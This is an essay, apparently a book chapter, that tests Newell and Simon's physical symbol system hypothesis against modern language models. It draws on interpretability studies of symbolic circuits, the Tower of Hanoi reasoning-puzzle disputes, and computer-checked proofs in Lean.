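The best-known case against hand-designed intelligence is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation had beaten methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that designs based on "how we think we think" fail in the long run.

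Much of GPS depended on human knowledge. Its designers watched people solve logic problems and built in what they saw, and people had to supply the differences and operators for each task. But Sutton's lesson is not an argument against search, which he names alongside learning as one of the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. AlphaZero, for example, still used search, but it had learned from its own games which moves to consider.

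Sutton simplifies the history. Deep Blue, his chess example, also relied on grandmasters' knowledge, and he concedes that vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as applying the same detector at every point in an image. His lesson is about how a system gets knowledge, not whether it needs any. Feigenbaum held that a system's power comes from its knowledge. His programme failed at getting people to enter that knowledge, but language models have absorbed far more of it than Cyc's staff could type in.

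The lesson does not refute the physical symbol system hypothesis either, because a machine could learn to be a symbol system. In their lecture, Newell and Simon treated how a system could construct its own problem space as an open question on the frontier of research. They did not insist that people would always have to construct it.

### Three places to look for symbols

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes step by step. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.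 The vector for "bat" can therefore lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The network finally gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Soar stores its symbols explicitly, but nothing in a transformer's design tells it to have any. They could still be in the network's activations, meaning the vectors it computes as it runs. They could be in the text the model writes while it reasons. Or they could be in a larger system, in which the model can also run code, keep files and call a proof checker. The 1976 definition gives a different result for each:

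| Requirement | Activations | Written reasoning | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, change, copy and destroy expressions | Creates and copies vectors, but cannot go back and change earlier ones | Creates and copies text, but can correct a line only by writing another | Does all four |
| Designation | Yes, in some cases that researchers have tested | Yes. If the text names a "peg C", later steps can depend on the name | Yes. A file name gives access to the file |
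| Interpretation | For some tasks | Often follows written instructions, but not reliably | Runs a stored program exactly |
| A symbol may designate any expression | Only in part | Yes. The model can write "call this equation E" | Yes |
| Some expression designates each process | No evidence that this is so | Only for processes that words can describe | Yes, if running the network counts as one process |
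| Processes exist to create any expression and change it in any way | No | Can write almost any text, but changes it only by rewriting | Yes |
| Expressions last until something changes or deletes them | Only while the model keeps the text in view | Only while the model keeps the text in view | Yes, in files |
| Practically unlimited number of expressions | No | Up to a limit on length | Limited only by storage |

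A large language model's activations fail several of the conditions for a physical symbol system. Its written reasoning comes closer to meeting them. The whole system meets them because a programming language such as Python does so in much the same way as Lisp. The computer already meets them before anyone runs a network on it.

Language models can't refute the claim of sufficiency. If one reaches general intelligence, its developers will have organised a physical symbol system, the computer, to exhibit it. That would be true whatever went on inside the network, so it would only weakly support Newell and Simon's account of how intelligence works.

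The necessity claim is at risk only if the intelligent system is the network alone. A network that could do everything a person can, without writing down steps or using tools, would be a strong counterexample. If it can do all this only by writing, checking and running expressions, the intelligent system includes those expressions.

### Variables inside a network

Newell and Simon said in a 1975 lecture that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes", because researchers can look inside them and relate structure to behaviour. Relating the two is harder in a trained network, whose developers can read every number in it without knowing what any of them is for. Researchers therefore change some of the numbers and observe how the output changes.

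Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 13 models from four families. In their simplest task, a model has to complete the last line of a pattern made of random tokens:

```
iac   ^  ilege  ^  iac
ptest ^  yi     ^  ptest
ks    ^  ixe    ^
```

The answer is "ks", because each complete line has the form ABA. If the lines had the form ABB, the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on having seen them together before. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B answered 95 per cent of such problems correctly.

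Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in each line and mark each one with a role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the late layers retrieve the token with that role in the unfinished line. The role works like an address in list processing, since it gives access to content stored elsewhere.

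Yang and colleagues transplanted activations between prompts to check that these heads respond to roles and not just to particular tokens. For example, "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but "cat" has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the early heads' output from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give, which would not have happened if those heads encoded only the word. The researchers also switched off heads in order of importance, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same effect.

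This is good evidence of something like designation. It also seems to pass a stricter test from the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025). Under this test, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto passes when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

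There is also some evidence of interpretation. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three families of models. Without any example of the rule, the models got 1 per cent of problems right. Wessel then injected a "function vector", a pattern of activity that researchers extract from prompts that do contain examples. The vector designates a process, which the network carries out, and accuracy rose to as much as 86 per cent.

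### Right answers without a rule

The roles Yang and colleagues found were not perfectly abstract, since they kept some information about the particular tokens. The evidence for GPT-2, the oldest of the four model families, was also ambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models probably implement an approximate version of the three stages. They pointed out that subject matter also affects people's reasoning when logically it should not.

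Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that a network can do well on such a task with no sign of abstract roles. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then swapped the internal representation of role A with that of role B and measured the "flip rate", how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means the network relies on abstract roles.

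| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever had one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The networks in the bottom row answered almost perfectly on new problems of the kind they had trained on, whatever their flip rate. When each token always had the same role in training, a network could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs without learning a rule. Li and Webb then reversed the tokens' roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, as one would expect if they had learned no rule, while networks with a large vocabulary still succeeded. So a high score on familiar problems is poor evidence of symbols. Some networks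 with small vocabularies eventually developed roles, but only when training continued long after they had started answering correctly.

Li and Webb also tried networks without the transformer features that seem suited to handling symbols. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train. They concluded that varied data, not the transformer's design, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

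That result also shows that "symbolic" has a weak meaning in this research. The plain network takes in one short row of tokens and returns one token. It has no lasting store of expressions, and it can't edit an expression or run one as a program. The flip rate detects an internal state that stands for a role regardless of which token fills it. Such a state is an important part of the 1976 definition, but a network can have one and still be far from a physical symbol system. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of the large models' three stages, and they applied the rule to the last line differently.

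### What networks do to the evidence about people

Newell and Simon based much of their case for necessity on evidence from people. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that language models weaken that kind of evidence. Researchers had inferred that the mind uses symbols from the way people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Networks now do these things too. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even in text from GPT-2, about 67 per cent of the sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. The past-tense network of 1986 was used to make the same argument, but the evidence is now much better. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the networks of their day did not recombine ideas freely, but that reply does not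 hold for today's language models.

The paper still gives symbols a role in understanding the mind. It distinguishes the problem a system solves from the steps by which it solves it, much as one can study a bird's flight through the aerodynamics of lift or through its feathers and muscles. Griffiths and colleagues think that grammar and logic may describe the problem very well, and that networks may better describe the steps. The physical symbol system hypothesis is about how an intelligent system is built, so on this view it would be wrong about people.

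Griffiths and colleagues describe several limits to the evidence. People learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, and networks trained on as much language as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Some of the circuits researchers have found stop working after small changes in sentence structure. The networks have also learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems made by people, and may have acquired a structure from them that they would not have developed otherwise.

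Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make a similar point about meaning in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem by using text that people have already connected to the world. Neither point rescues the claim of necessity, which concerns what an intelligent system is, regardless of who taught it.

### The puzzles come back

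In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested language models on puzzles that GPS and its successors had worked on. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, swapping rows of checkers, and a version of river crossing. In the river crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

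"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, with versions of the same models that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although they were still well below their output limit.

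The models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm. This is the most relevant result for the hypothesis, because a physical symbol system must be able to carry out a stored procedure. A model that loses track even with the procedure in front of it is a poor interpreter, at least when it has to write out every step.

Critics replied that some of the tests were unfair. The researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt, and the number of moves in the tower doubles with each disk:

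| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens available per move |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 251 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 |

No model could list the moves for 15 disks in that space. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models instead had to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models could therefore produce the method, but the program is a textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data. The computer also does the step-by-step work, so the test shows that the model and computer together can solve the puzzle, but not how well a model follows a long procedure in writing.

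The river puzzle had a worse problem, because some of its cases were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the Apple experiments had included crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which can't be solved. GPS had likewise failed to find a walk that crosses each of the bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which is also impossible. In the paper's own tests, which used only solvable crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they worked in stages. Eight disks need only 255 moves, so the limit on output length can't explain that failure.

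In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request to a language model for each move, giving it the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. The system collected answers for each move until one was several votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that showed signs of confusion.

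A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row. But if the system takes votes on each move until one answer is three ahead, and the errors are independent, a wrong answer wins only about once in a billion moves. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then about one in a thousand.

The 20-disk run shows that a system built from language models can carry out a very long exact procedure. It is not evidence that the model could plan the solution, since people supplied the rule and divided the task into single moves. An ordinary program kept track of the position.

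The puzzles are also a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. The models in the Apple study are several generations old, and their successors have helped produce proofs that are much longer and less repetitive than lists of tower moves. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has 17 million lines. The dispute still matters for the narrower question of how reliably a network follows a procedure without outside help.

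### Learned guesses and exact checks

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of a network and a symbol system working together. The first theorem that the Logic Theorist proved, "if p implies not-p, then not-p", takes two lines in Lean:

```
theorem first (p : Prop) (h : p → ¬p) : ¬p :=
  fun hp => h hp hp
```

Here, `h` is the assumption that p implies not-p. To prove not-p, the second line assumes p and calls this assumption `hp`. Applying `h` to `hp` gives not-p, and applying that to `hp` gives a contradiction. Without the last `hp`, the expression proves only not-p where a contradiction is required, so Lean rejects it. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every proof, regardless of its length or author.

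A language model is good at suggesting what to try. It writes a possible proof, the proof checker Lean shows where the proof fails, and the model tries again. In Newell and Simon's terms, Lean is the test for solutions and the model is the generator of candidates. The model learned to generate candidates from examples, whereas Newell, Simon and Shaw had to write the generators for the Logic Theorist and GPS themselves.

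*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a large-scale use of this combination. Mathematicians had classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, in a proof of about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff turned that proof into a form that a computer could check. The work uncovered mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

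The agents started from a proof that people had already found, so the project is better evidence of accurate reasoning on a huge scale than of discovery. It also shows that exact symbols help catch errors. A network that is right almost every time will still make mistakes somewhere in 15,000 pages, as will human experts, and the checker catches faulty steps from both. But this does not prove that intelligence requires a checker, since mathematicians proved theorems for centuries without Lean.

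### Refuted, vindicated or too loose to decide

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, has long thought that the symbolic account of the mind is wrong. In a 2015 talk at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols", he compared belief in symbols inside the head to physicists' old belief that an aether carried light. He argued that because people take in words and produce words, they assume there must be something like words in between. Language models give his view much more support than it had in 2015, because they use language fluently even though nobody programmed them with internal sentences.

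Refuting the claim that physical symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence would require a generally intelligent system that is not one. The AI systems closest to general intelligence write out their reasoning, run programs and keep files, all of which involve symbols. Griffiths and colleagues make a strong case that the older evidence for symbols in human thought no longer counts for much, but this removes support for the necessity claim without proving it false.

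Others think the symbolic side has won. Yang and colleagues wrote that their results could be seen as "a vindication" of the old claim that human abilities depend on some form of symbol processing, since the networks had developed their own. They added that the results count against claims that such mechanisms must be innate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, argued in 2025 that models that run code vindicate the idea of combining networks with symbols.

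The circuits that Yang and colleagues found don't vindicate Newell and Simon's hypothesis, because they meet only a few of its conditions. Marcus has a better case, since a model and a code interpreter together form a system that meets all of them. But the success of such systems only shows that symbols help, while Newell and Simon claimed that general intelligence is impossible without them.

The third position goes back to Touretzky and Pomerleau, who objected in 1994 that the hypothesis is trivial if every signal counts as a symbol. On that reading, language models satisfy the hypothesis, but so does any other program.

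The strict definition avoids that problem, but Newell and Simon were much less precise about where an intelligent system ends than about what a symbol system must be able to do. This hardly mattered in 1976, because a program like GPS kept its symbols and did its reasoning in the same memory. But whether a language model qualifies as a symbol system depends on whether the text, the files and the proof checker count as part of the system.

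Researchers could make the question more definite by testing the same network with all its tools, with only its written reasoning, and with neither. Shojaee and colleagues ran a small version of this test. Written reasoning made no difference or did harm on the easy puzzles and helped on the medium ones, but the models failed the hardest puzzles even with it.
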